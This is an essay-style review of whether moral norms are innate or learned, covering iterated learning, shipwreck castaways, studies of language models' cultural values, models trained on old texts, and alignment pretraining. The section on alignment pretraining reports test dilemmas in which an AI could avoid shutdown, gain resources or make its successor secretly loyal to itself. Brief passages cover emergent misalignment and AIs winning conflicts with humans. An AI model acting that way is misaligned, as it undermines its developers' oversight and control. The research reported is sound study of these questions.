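Researchers can also pass information along a chain of people. The first person learns from examples and then produces new examples for the second person to learn from, and so on. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out mathematically where such a chain ends up. In their model, each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability they give to each possibility before they see any examples. Learners revise these probabilities by Bayes' rule and then adopt one possibility at random, according to the revised probabilities. If everyone has the same prior, the chance that a learner far down the chain holds a given view equals that view's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed. This happens because every learner applies the prior again, so the first learner's influence fades along the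 chain.

The model was about language, but it applies equally well to a norm. Suppose hunters can either share meat equally or keep most of it for themselves, and they follow their own norm nine times out of ten. Children give equal sharing a prior of 0.7, and each child learns by watching one hunter divide one kill. If the hunter keeps most of the meat, the child's probability that equal sharing is the norm falls to

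0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21.

If the hunter shares equally, it rises to 0.95. So even if everyone in the first generation thinks hunters should keep the meat, 28% of the second generation will favour equal sharing, then 45% of the third and 55% of the fourth. The figure eventually settles at 70%.

When children see more examples, the chain reaches the same end point more slowly. If each child watched the same hunter divide ten kills, children would copy their elders so accurately that support for equal sharing would take about 320 generations to get halfway to 70%. That is around 8,000 years, longer than written history. A society's norms could therefore depend on its past in practice, even if they would eventually reflect only learners' biases.

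The chain also doesn't lead every island to the same culture. If many islands went through this process, about 70% would have equal sharing at any one time. Specifying an island's norm would take 0.88 bits on average, only slightly less than the one bit needed if children had no bias. With a prior of 0.99, it would take only 0.08 bits. Drives can therefore replace most of the information in culture only if they make people strongly prefer one norm to the alternatives.

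However, weak preferences can have large effects if learners always adopt whichever norm seems most probable. Suppose half of all kills are too small to reveal the hunter's norm. Children who see one of these small kills will all choose equal sharing, because their prior favours it. In the long run, about 92% of people will favour equal sharing, whether the prior was 0.51 or 0.89. This is one way that the slight biases Sripada described could make a norm nearly universal.

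The result can also fail in other ways. Children learn from several people, and in some models this means the outcome no longer depends on their biases alone. Circumstances can also shape norms. For example, a norm for dividing meat will probably depend on how much game there is. If people with one norm have more children or attract more imitators, that norm may spread even though learners are biased against it. Griffiths and Kalish also discuss "sinks", states that a chain can enter but never leave. A society that silenced every doubter might come close to one, because no child would hear doubt expressed. If there are several sinks, a society's starting point can affect which one it ends up in.

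Laboratory chains can reveal people's biases, but not whether those biases are innate. In an experiment reported in Kalish (2007), volunteers learned a mathematical relationship from one another's answers, and the chains settled on the learners' biases, as the theory predicts. But these biases, or priors, include everything that makes an idea easy to adopt, such as knowledge from other subjects and limits on memory. *Model 16*, a tutorial on these models, points out that people can also acquire their priors from culture. If a chain of American students settled on equal sharing, they might be recreating what they had learned at nursery school.

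### Castaways and communes

Nicholas Christakis, a sociologist and doctor at Yale, looked for real groups that had been forced to organise their own society. In Quillette's *So This Is the (Real) Tale of Our Castaways* (2019), he describes searching through more than 9,000 shipwrecks and finding 20 that left at least 19 people stranded on land for two months or more. Violence and murder were not typical. Many groups shared food, nursed the sick and dug wells together, and those that did best tended to have friendships and leaders who weren't brutal. Julia M. Klein's profile of Christakis in The Pennsylvania Gazette reports cannibalism in two of the 20 cases.

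Christakis argues that genes give every society the same eight features, which he calls the social suite: love for partners and children, friendship, social networks, cooperation, a preference for one's own group, mild hierarchy, teaching and learning, and recognition of individuals. In his view, culture changes only how people express them. For example, people everywhere love their partners, but societies differ in how many partners they allow. This still leaves a lot to culture, since most of the rules in an ethnography are about how people express such dispositions.

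The castaways are weak evidence of what people would do without culture, because they brought theirs with them. After the Blenden Hall ran aground in 1821, the survivors split into factions, sometimes by class, rank, sex and race, and three groups competed to build boats. When crew members attacked the passengers, the captain tried to have the ringleaders flogged. Half the castaways from the Julia Ann were Mormons, and the captain found them "so easy to be governed". The four survivors of Le Tigre, a smaller wreck outside the main sample, kept the rankings of sex and race they had arrived with. The men took special care to protect the only woman, and they killed and ate the only Black survivor first.

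Christakis acknowledges that the castaways were mostly men, often came from a single culture and were used to a ship's chain of command. His evidence also comes largely from survivors who wrote for readers at home seeking thrilling stories, and groups with no survivors left no such accounts. Few of these camps lasted long enough for children to grow up in them. In 1761 French sailors left 60 enslaved people on a tiny island in the Indian Ocean, where seven women and a baby were still alive 15 years later. A group can develop new customs in that time, but the adults had all grown up with customs learned elsewhere.

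Groups with similar drives and cultures can also behave very differently. WGBH's *Our Compulsion to Be Good* (2019) recounts Christakis's comparison of two ships wrecked on the same island south of New Zealand in 1864. The Grafton's five men worked together to save a sick crewmate, and all survived until their rescue about two years later. The Invercauld's 19 survivors left a man to die at the bottom of a cliff, and only three lived to be rescued. Christakis thinks cooperation made the difference. It may have, but five people are also easier to feed than 19, and hunger can make people selfish.

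Christakis also studied communities founded on purpose, including American communes and Israeli kibbutzim. Some tried to stop couples and families from competing with the group for loyalty. The Shakers forbade sex, while other communities encouraged all members to have sex with each other. He thinks such rules conflict with human nature and can't last without great effort. The Shakers lasted more than two centuries, but they had to recruit from outside. However, the founders of most communes had grown up among married couples and still lived near them. When members went back to living as couples, they may have been following their drives, their upbringing or both.

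### What the islanders would probably rebuild

No direct test has shown whether people would recreate the same moral norms. The islanders would probably look after their children, make friends, favour their own group, defer to some people more than others and have some idea of property and a fair share. These concerns appear in nearly every society, and people with ordinary drives who had to live together would have reasons to reinvent them. But no evidence suggests that the islanders would reinvent a holy day on Friday, a sailmaker's share of the whale or a ban on marrying the child of a mother's sister. Such rules seem to be learned from others, like the words of a language or the song dialect of a honeyeater.

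The Americas provide a rough test, because people there had almost no contact with Africa, Asia or Europe for more than 10,000 years. By 1492, there were kings, priests, markets and slaves on both sides of the Atlantic, but the gods, calendars and marriage rules were very different. The test is imperfect because the first Americans arrived with a culture, and some of it may have survived. The features people would recreate aren't necessarily good ones, since slavery appeared on both sides.

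The hardest cases are values such as the equal worth of strangers, which are now widespread but were rare for most of history. Perhaps most societies would eventually adopt this value, or perhaps its spread depended on an unusual run of events, as some historians think abolition did. Observing one real island wouldn't settle the matter. If its people came to value strangers equally, that result would be almost as likely if each isolated society had a 70% chance of developing the value as if it had a 99% chance. Distinguishing between the two would take at least several islands that had never had contact with one another.

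## Whose values language models express

Engineers can train the same kind of language model on different bodies of text, but nobody can raise children in isolation to see what they would value. A language model learns mostly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, by predicting text that people have written. In post-training, its developers use examples and ratings to turn it into an assistant with a particular manner. A model has no innate drives such as hunger and no parents to raise it, so any opinion in its answers about divorce or obedience has to come from the text, the developers or the way someone asks the question.

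Researchers can measure a model's default answers or how well it imitates a named culture. For example, they can ask it how justifiable divorce is, or ask how Pakistanis would answer that question. A sociologist in Melbourne might predict Pakistani answers accurately while agreeing with few of them, and a model could likewise predict them accurately while giving mostly different answers by default.

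### Default answers

Early studies found that language models' default answers leaned towards rich Western countries. Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that the answers most resembled opinions in the United States and some countries in Europe and South America. Atari and colleagues (2023) found that the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the models' answers resembled those of its people. Tao and colleagues (2024) placed five OpenAI models near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes GPT-3, a model from 2020, as having an "American accent", meaning a preference for autonomy, individual rights and markets.

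"Western" may no longer be the best description of language models' values. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, scoring both on Schwartz's ten types of value. On their measure, the largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, but most models were further than that from even the most similar country. The models also clustered together. Many were closest to a type of respondent who scores high on novelty, power and independence and makes up about a tenth of the people surveyed.

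A model's country of origin did not predict its values in any simple way. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the chat model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were both nearest to that adventurous type. Doubao 1.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was nearest to a more conventional type, as were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Some of the difference between models and people may arise because people answered a survey and the models responded to 625 designed scenarios. Zhang and colleagues also report that 11 of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the people of any country. That is less surprising given that querying one model repeatedly is like asking one person the same questions all year, and one person's answers vary less than a nation's. The difference in method less easily explains why the models cluster together, because they all faced the same scenarios.

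Zhang and colleagues attribute the clustering to post-training. That is plausible, but models also learn from many of the same web pages, and comparing finished models can't easily separate the two causes. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) similarly suggests that models lean towards recent opinion partly because people living today rate their answers.

Differences between a Western model and a Chinese one are hard to attribute to their training text, because the models also differ in their developers, their raters and the laws they have to comply with. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) compared two such models on 200 questions and reports that GPT-4 was strongly individualist and the Chinese model collectivist. But the study asked each question only once, and its description of the method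 names two possible Chinese models without specifying which was used.

### Dilemmas instead of questionnaires

Models often give evasive answers to direct questions. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) asked three small open models to answer survey questions as people from Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam. Llama refused to answer 10% of the time after a short instruction and 30% after a longer one. About 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or a 6 out of 10.

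The researchers therefore turned ten topics from the World Values Survey into 600 dilemmas about families, workplaces and the law. For example, a model has to support or oppose a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, rather than rate the importance of religion. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, so the models could not refuse to choose. All three models gave answers that were more secular, and more concerned with self-expression, than they had under direct questioning.

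The dilemmas may not measure the same values as the survey. For example, a devout Hindu at a mostly Christian firm might welcome elective holidays because she could take Diwali off. Dang and colleagues gave both kinds of question to 65 Vietnamese people and found a reliable link between their answers on six of the ten topics.

People's general answers can also be a poor guide to what they would do. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in standard values questionnaires and to say which values should come first in concrete situations, such as a family disagreement. The questionnaires only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. So a model could match a country's questionnaire answers perfectly and still give advice that most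 people there thought wrong.

### Imitating a named country

A model can imitate a country's survey answers fairly well while knowing little about its culture. Most disagreement on a typical survey question is within countries, so someone who knew only the world average would come reasonably close to most countries' averages. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a somewhat similar pattern. Models' answers for different countries were very close together and near the middle of the scale on nearly all of the six cultural dimensions. Matching the language to the country usually helped.

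*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether about 20 models could reproduce countries' average views on subjects such as divorce and drinking alcohol. For most models, the researchers compared the probability of a sentence like "In Pakistan, divorce is always justifiable" with that of the same sentence ending in "never justifiable". The correlation with the World Values Survey was 0.44 for the version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), 0.04 for the much larger Llama 3.3, and −0.33 for Llama 2. GPT-4o did considerably better than most, but the researchers couldn't see its probabilities and asked it for a numerical rating instead, so its result isn't directly comparable with those based on probabilities.

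These correlations also mix differences between topics with differences between countries. A model that gave the same answers for every country would still show some correlation if it rated divorce as more acceptable than political violence, as people everywhere do.

More detailed instructions can improve imitation. Dang and colleagues got better results, especially for Vietnam and India, when they gave a model a summary of the country's answers to the World Values Survey than when they just told it to be a person living there. They conclude that the models already contained the relevant cultural information and needed help to express it, but the summary itself supplied much of that information. Yao and colleagues also found that naming a culture brought models' answers closer to those of its members, but the simulated members varied less than the real ones and resembled some subgroups much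 more than others.

The largest recent test, *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), also examines whether models can track how survey answers change over time. It uses 10,360 cases in which a survey asked the same question in the same country in two different years, covering 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. Six models, including GPT-5.4, had to predict the percentage of people who chose each answer in each year. To separate failure to track change from a general lack of knowledge, the researchers excluded the quarter of questions on which each model did worst.

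The models' predictions were often close to the results for one of the two years. But where opinion had clearly changed, both of a model's predictions were closer to the same year's results in 80–87% of cases, and each was closer to its own year's results in only 9–15%. When the researchers changed the date, the models usually got the direction of large changes in opinion right but underestimated their size.

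### How far to trust the tests

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that many such tests rely on three assumptions that researchers seldom check. The first is that a model's cultural leaning stays the same when the wording, order or format of the questions changes. The second is that a model that agrees with Danes about religion, for example, is likely to agree with them about raising children. The third is that a model told to answer like a Dane will reliably do so. Khan and colleagues tested all three and found serious problems, including answers that shifted when only the presentation of a question changed.

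Other studies contain examples of this. Llama 3.3 scored almost zero when Mohammadi and colleagues used the probabilities of sentences, but Saha and colleagues found that the same model could often predict a country's opinions when they asked it for percentages, though the questions also differed. Llama 2 had a correlation of −0.60 with a second survey, by the Pew Research Center. A model that knew nothing about moral attitudes should score about zero, so a strongly negative figure suggests the method was measuring something else, such as how common certain phrases are.

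Unreliable answers can be mistaken for a finding. If a model chose numbers from 1 to 10 at random, its average for every country would be about 5.5, and the results would seem to show that it portrays all cultures as moderate and alike. Unreliable answers could partly explain the clustering near the middle of the scale in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*.

The objection doesn't undermine every result. Zhang and colleagues queried each model 150,000 times, and random choices can't explain why the models' answers were far from human averages in a similar direction. Dang and colleagues' three models leaned secular in both direct questions and dilemmas, and the researchers shuffled the order of the options. Saha and colleagues asked for whole distributions, kept only questions on which a model was fairly accurate, and got similar results with different definitions of a large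 change. It is reasonable to believe that models resemble one another and understate cultural change.

But the evidence is much weaker for claims that a particular model is "closest to Denmark", or that it shares a country's values in general because it agreed with people there on a few questions. Many of the models in these studies were also small or are now well behind the best ones.

### Models trained only on old texts

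Changing the text while keeping the learner the same is a cleaner way to find out what culture contributes. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English texts published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. To make it conversational, its developers trained it on material from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias of the time.

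In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete sentences on 12 moral subjects, such as "The death penalty for a person who has committed murder is". They sampled each answer 25 times and usually used the majority result. The two models gave opposing answers on 10 of the 12 subjects. In talkie's answers, marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful" because racial differences were bad for harmony. Its answers on hitting a disobedient child were mixed.

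Ten out of 12 is too high an estimate of how often the two would disagree, because Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects. They took four of them from a list weighted towards questions on which American opinion had changed a lot. They also made GPT-5.5 choose a side, because it had taken none in 94 of its first 300 answers.

The evidence that talkie differs from a modern assistant is much better than the evidence that it agrees with the public of 1930. Its answers matched majority opinion on five of the eight subjects from old Gallup polls, but coin tosses would match at least five 36% of the time. The test is also a little unfair to talkie, because the polls date from 1936 to 1969 and opinion may have changed since 1930.

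GPT-5.5 and talkie also differ in size, design and post-training. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's page on a model-sharing site, includes a better comparison for talkie, a second model with the same design and the same amount of training computation, but trained on modern text. Both models are available without post-training, so comparing those versions would also exclude most of the developers' influence. Yakura and colleagues recommend this pair for future work. Nobody can say how much of the disagreement comes from the text until someone puts the same moral questions to both models.

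Modern views may also have got into the conversational version of talkie, because its developers used another language model to judge its answers during post-training. (Yakura and colleagues' article is inconsistent about whether the 12 answers came from that version.) Leaks of modern text into the original training data seem less of a problem. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that talkie predicts text from before its cut-off date better (1.14 bits per byte) than text from after it (1.61), as you would expect if it had not been trained on the later text.

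Similar models now exist for other dates and languages. Researchers in Zurich have trained the Ranke-4B family of models, with cut-offs at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to a summary on daily.dev. Comparing these models could show how adding a few more years of historical text changes what the same design produces. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

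*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports on Polish models trained on texts from before 1918. Given a period headline about "the Jewish question", the smaller of two models wrote a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. The larger model imitated a demographic analysis, with invented and contradictory figures. Given a neutral opening phrase, the larger model wrote an ordinary birth notice. These are single samples, and the headline was very likely to elicit prejudice, so they show that the smaller model had learned the period's antisemitism but not how often it would express it unprompted.

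### Nine centuries of Llama

An earlier project, *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), covered a much longer period. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, the researchers took copies of the modern model Llama 3 in two sizes and trained them further on texts from that century, producing 18 models in all. They then taught the models to follow instructions, using about 3,000 examples chosen to be free of moral opinions and references to any period, and tested the models' values with thousands of questions.

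The further apart the models' centuries were, the more their worldviews generally differed, for example on whether God's purpose or chance explained the universe. Their moral foundations, such as concern about harm, fairness and loyalty, stayed similar throughout. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic parts of morality have been relatively stable. This would fit the ethnographies, where broad concerns recur but specific rules don't.

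However, all the models started as copies of Llama 3, which had already learned from an enormous amount of modern text. A relatively small amount of medieval text may have changed how a model discussed God without changing what it had learned about harm. If so, the stability comes from Llama's earlier training and isn't evidence that human values stayed the same. Another modern model had also cleaned up the old texts and put them into modern English, which could have softened unfamiliar ideas. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the training may not have captured the full range of past values, and they later made a second set of models in the hope of doing better. Models like talkie avoid the first problem because they never learn from modern text.

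### What people never wrote down

A language model that perfectly captured the text from 1930 would still not represent everyone alive then. Yakura and colleagues point out that surviving texts mostly come from literate people with connections to institutions. A judge left thousands of pages, for example, while his maid may have left none. Archives then lost some of what people wrote, and libraries have scanned only part of the rest. *Chronologic* (2026) adds that a model trained on text from the past may still have difficulty reproducing any specific perspective from that time, because its training data mixes the work of fashion writers and historians.

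The imbalance between languages is just as large. More than 99.9% of the documents in *ProgressGym* are in English, so its nine centuries of text don't represent the history of human values as a whole. Outsiders wrote much of the record of many small societies, as in the archive of ethnographies that researchers searched for moral universals. A model that learned about the BaYaka from such accounts would learn what visitors chose to record.

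Some norms are also less likely than others to be written down, whoever is writing. Etiquette manuals explain rules that readers might get wrong, but few people write about a rule that everyone they know learned by watching, which is how most BaYaka learn to share. Sermons and advice columns may make some conduct seem more common than it is, because they may describe what the writer wished people did.

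More text from the same sources won't necessarily fill these gaps. The sailmaker's share of a whale in Lamalera is on record because a visitor to the village wrote it down. Without that record, a model's answer would still be a guess, even if it were trained on every other book in the world.

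## Whether training on human data can replace a cultural upbringing

A child in Lahore or Stockholm learns her society's rule on cousin marriage and usually comes to feel that it is right. A language model can learn both societies' rules from text. It is much more controversial whether training on human data can also give a model anything like concern for a norm.

### What an AI could inherit

Millidge, who expects a model trained on human language to form human-like concepts of value, thinks that larger models with more data should form better ones. He also thinks an AI may have an advantage over people. Someone who believes in temperance may still love wine, because innate drives often pull against ideals. Developers don't have to give an AI those drives, and they can reward it more consistently than parents reward a child. It could then live by what people profess instead of what they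 do. (Ideals aren't always better than instincts, though. A mother who bound her daughter's feet was following an ideal, and presumably had to suppress some pity to do it.)

Developers would still have to use rewards to link the AI's behaviour to the right concepts, which Millidge considers the harder part. The link would also have to hold when someone tried to trick the AI, or when the AI's planning produced a way round it.

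In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Robin Hanson defines "genes" as whatever in people codes for their own and their descendants' behaviour, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. His post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* counts AIs as descendants because they are "inheriting pretty much everything about our culture that they are capable of inheriting". A novelist who imitates Tolstoy would be a descendant of Tolstoy in the same sense. One reader objected that people care about their biological descendants for reasons that don't apply to everything else the word can cover.

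An AI could inherit most of human culture and still end up with values that people today would hate. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson expects AIs to change their priorities and win conflicts with the humans they descend from, as later generations always have.

### Levers without machinery

Yudkowsky's essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) retells a science-fiction plot in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. They pry a lever off its bridge and fit it to their own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake of copying a lever without the machinery behind it when they propose to raise an AI with kind but occasionally strict parents. Kindness and strictness work on a child because evolution built the machinery that responds to them. People overlook this machinery because every child has it, while upbringings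 vary.

Yudkowsky adds that responding to the environment takes more genetic machinery than having a fixed trait. An animal that always grows thick fur needs genes for fur, but one that grows it only in cold weather also needs a way to sense the cold and connect it to fur growth. Absorbing a culture is a response of this kind, which is why, in his example, a fish can't be raised as a Mormon. Humans also do more than copy their surroundings. Children who grow up among speakers of a mix of partial languages develop a full language with its own grammar, and Soviet indoctrination failed to produce selfless workers.

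Byrnes agrees that a loving family isn't enough. He notes that some people who tried raising wolves and chimpanzees at home lost limbs. He would give an AI human-like social instincts first and suitable experience afterwards. He also suspects that its upbringing might not matter for long. An AI that kept learning would tend to settle into whatever behaviour was rewarded in the real world, much as grown children drop their parents' habits after moving to another city. But early experience could have lasting effects if the AI acted on its first desires before it outgrew them, for example by rewriting its own code.

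Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, guess that our ancestors learned to predict one another by using their own brains as a template, and that this shortcut is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on his toe. They say AIs lack this shortcut. A language model has no body and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. They also argue that a species with different brains would have reacted differently to each event in human history, and that the differences would have compounded.

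The argument from machinery was stronger when people wrote AI programs by hand. In 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether programmers would write code, line by line, for the resentment of a teenager who feels cheated. Programmers no longer have to do this, because a model can learn from text. Novels, diaries and internet forums record what adults say to teenagers and how the teenagers react, so a model that learns to predict this text must learn something about how one leads to the other. In Yudkowsky's terms, the adults' words are levers, and with enough examples of their effects, a learner can approximate the machinery they act on.

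A model can predict that someone will sulk without being inclined to sulk itself. To predict text well, it must be able to write the next line for both a nurse and a poisoner. Yudkowsky may have been wrong about how a machine would acquire human responses but right that something else must determine which of them govern its behavior.

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about AI should also apply to our distant descendants. If nobody can predict what a trained mind will want outside its training, nobody should be able to predict what our descendants will want after culture has changed them. Some people answered that humans are less pliable than AIs, but Hanson sees much less difference, because culture makes humans quite pliable. The speed at which Americans changed their minds about interracial marriage supports him. However,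 the people who changed their minds had roughly the same hunger, fear and need for company as before. Future humans will probably share most of those drives too, so we have some idea of how far their values could change, which we don't have for an AI.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* takes the view that models are better compared with older technologies for passing on culture than with children. The question of whether a technology has internalized the values it conveys doesn't arise for a reference work such as Wikipedia. The comparison suits a model that answers questions about marriage customs, but it is less helpful for a model that works on a task by itself for a day, because the model's actions then matter as well as the information it provides.

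### A child and a language model compared

| | A child | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The talk, faces and actions of a fairly small number of people | An enormous amount of text by people the model never meets |
| Motive to adopt norms | Probably innate social drives, such as a wish for approval | None needed, since training adjusts the model directly |
| Correction by others | Relatives, friends and strangers object, often immediately | Developers supply example answers, compare answers or score finished tasks |
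| Consequences of its own acts | Other people get hurt, hit back, forgive or remember | None in pretraining, and later mostly a score |
| Timing | Norms come along with language, over many years | General text comes first, and most deliberate training in conduct comes at the end |

The main part of training for one set of small models described below used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need nearly 3,000 years to read that much. This amount of text helps make up for never seeing reactions such as a grandmother's frown, but it can't supply norms that nobody wrote down.

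The critics' best point is that models have no motive to learn, but a lack of motive has advantages for developers. Each training step changes a model's parameters whether or not it has any drive to learn, so it can't ignore a lesson the way a teenager can ignore an adult. This also makes it easier for later training to undo the lesson.

Training also fills some of the role that evolution played in shaping a child's instincts. In the discussion of Hanson's reply, a reader quotes Maarten Boudry's comparison of AI developers with dog breeders, who select against aggression by deciding which animals have puppies. A wolf cub raised in a loving home still has a wolf's instincts, but breeding changes those instincts, and training can in effect do the same for an AI. Byrnes's comparison with wolves and chimpanzees may therefore be too pessimistic.

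The lack of consequences is a harder objection to dismiss. A boy who grabs his sister's toy sees her cry, and she may kick him. A model may have read thousands of descriptions of similar scenes, but it doesn't act on anyone during pretraining. It begins to act only in later training, often in simulations where nobody can get hurt.

### Changing what models read about AI

The best evidence on how training text affects a model's behavior comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, whose training text differed in what it said about AI. The first was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI and of sinister machines such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the main training text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents, written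 by language models, about AIs in difficult situations. The AIs behaved well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. One action was always misaligned but tempting because, for example, it would help an AI gain resources or avoid being shut down. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the dilemmas but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

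| What the model read | Situations in the extra documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, because the researchers presented the two options in both orders. The ordinary model scored close to that, even after reading an enormous amount of human writing and whatever ethics it contained. This may be partly because such a small model often misunderstood the question. But the filtered model did better, so some of the problem came from what people write about AI. Human norms may carry over to an "AI assistant" more easily if a model has read fewer stories in which AIs are villains.

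The biggest improvement came from text that other models wrote on request. It included an average of 2,815 documents about well-behaved AIs for each dilemma it covered, so it isn't surprising that the model gave the approved answer to those. More impressively, the model did at least as well in situations the documents didn't cover. But the test measured a model's predictions of how an AI assistant would behave in a single choice, which could differ from what the model would do over a long task. The researchers also had the budget for only one training run per version.

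The effect persisted after post-training, in which all four models were trained on the same 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model whose pretraining included text about badly behaved AIs also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to target.

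The timing of the documents about well-behaved AIs mattered less than one might expect from how children learn. In a comparison of timings, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time when the researchers added the documents throughout training and 15.2% when they added them only in the last 1%. In an 18-year childhood, the last 1% would be about two months.

Parents also explain the reasons for rules, in the hope that children will learn more from later examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes a test of a similar idea on six models, using opinions about cream cheese. Some copies of each model read documents that connected cream cheese with affordability, some read documents that connected it with America, and some read neither. The researchers then fine-tuned copies on examples that either did or did not favour cream cheese. If the documents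 shape what a model learns from the examples, then favouring cream cheese should make a model more pro-American when it has read the documents about America. The measure of this is an interaction:

(both − documents only) − (examples only − neither).

Suppose a model's pro-American score is 40 with neither the documents nor the examples, 50 with only the documents, and 42 with only the examples. If the score is 52 with both, the interaction is 0 because the two effects add up. If it is 65, the interaction is 13, and the documents have changed what the model learns from the examples. The researchers found strong evidence that the documents shifted models' leanings by themselves, but only weak evidence of an interaction. The results varied a lot between models.

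### How later training changes values

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation usually follows, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked four small models through both stages. They repeatedly asked the models the same 550 questions across 11 topics, including whether a country should stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

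Fine-tuning quickly changed a small Llama model's answers on immigration. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the share of neutral answers by only one point and supportive ones by 15. In samples of the training data, 72% of the WildChat material was neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca material was supportive.

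People made both collections mainly to improve models' ability to follow instructions, not to teach views on immigration. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, the chatbot in the conversations, which often declined to take sides. So some of what looks like a model's values may be a response style it learned from another model.

Preference optimisation then hardly changed the models' views, at least with two widely used collections of paired answers. The better and worse answers in these collections differed mainly in style and usually took much the same position. Similarly, a child whose parents corrected only her grammar would learn little about ethics from their corrections. Bhatia and colleagues also created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With these pairs, one common method changed the models' views a great deal, and another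 changed them modestly. A third, which penalises a model for moving far from its earlier answers, left their views almost unchanged.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The researchers compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The released and unreleased versions had very similar scores on tests that included moral dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat at programming. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

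These results seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who found that the effects of pretraining persisted. The difference could arise because later training has the most influence on the subjects it covers. WildChat and Alpaca contain many opinions on public issues, but the safety examples that Tice and colleagues used in post-training were mostly about toxic language and dangerous requests, and had little to do with AIs that seek power. The models may therefore have kept their earlier expectations about such AIs. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, so their experiment can't test this explanation.

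Later training can also change a model's behavior on subjects it doesn't cover. Earlier research found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of effect under a range of other conditions. We wouldn't expect a carpenter who learned to make unsafe chairs to become malicious in other ways. But a model is trained on text about many kinds of people, and training it on bad code may make it more likely to write as a malicious person would. Tice and colleagues found that training on text about well-behaved AIs didn't protect their models from this effect.

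### Learning generosity from a cooking game

Human data can also record what people did. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, trained agents on the behaviour of 300 American adults in an online game, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each player had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible. The player's onions were close to the stove, while a second cook had to walk much further for theirs. Players could leave onions on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this took time and so lowered their score. They didn't know that the second cook was a computer program.

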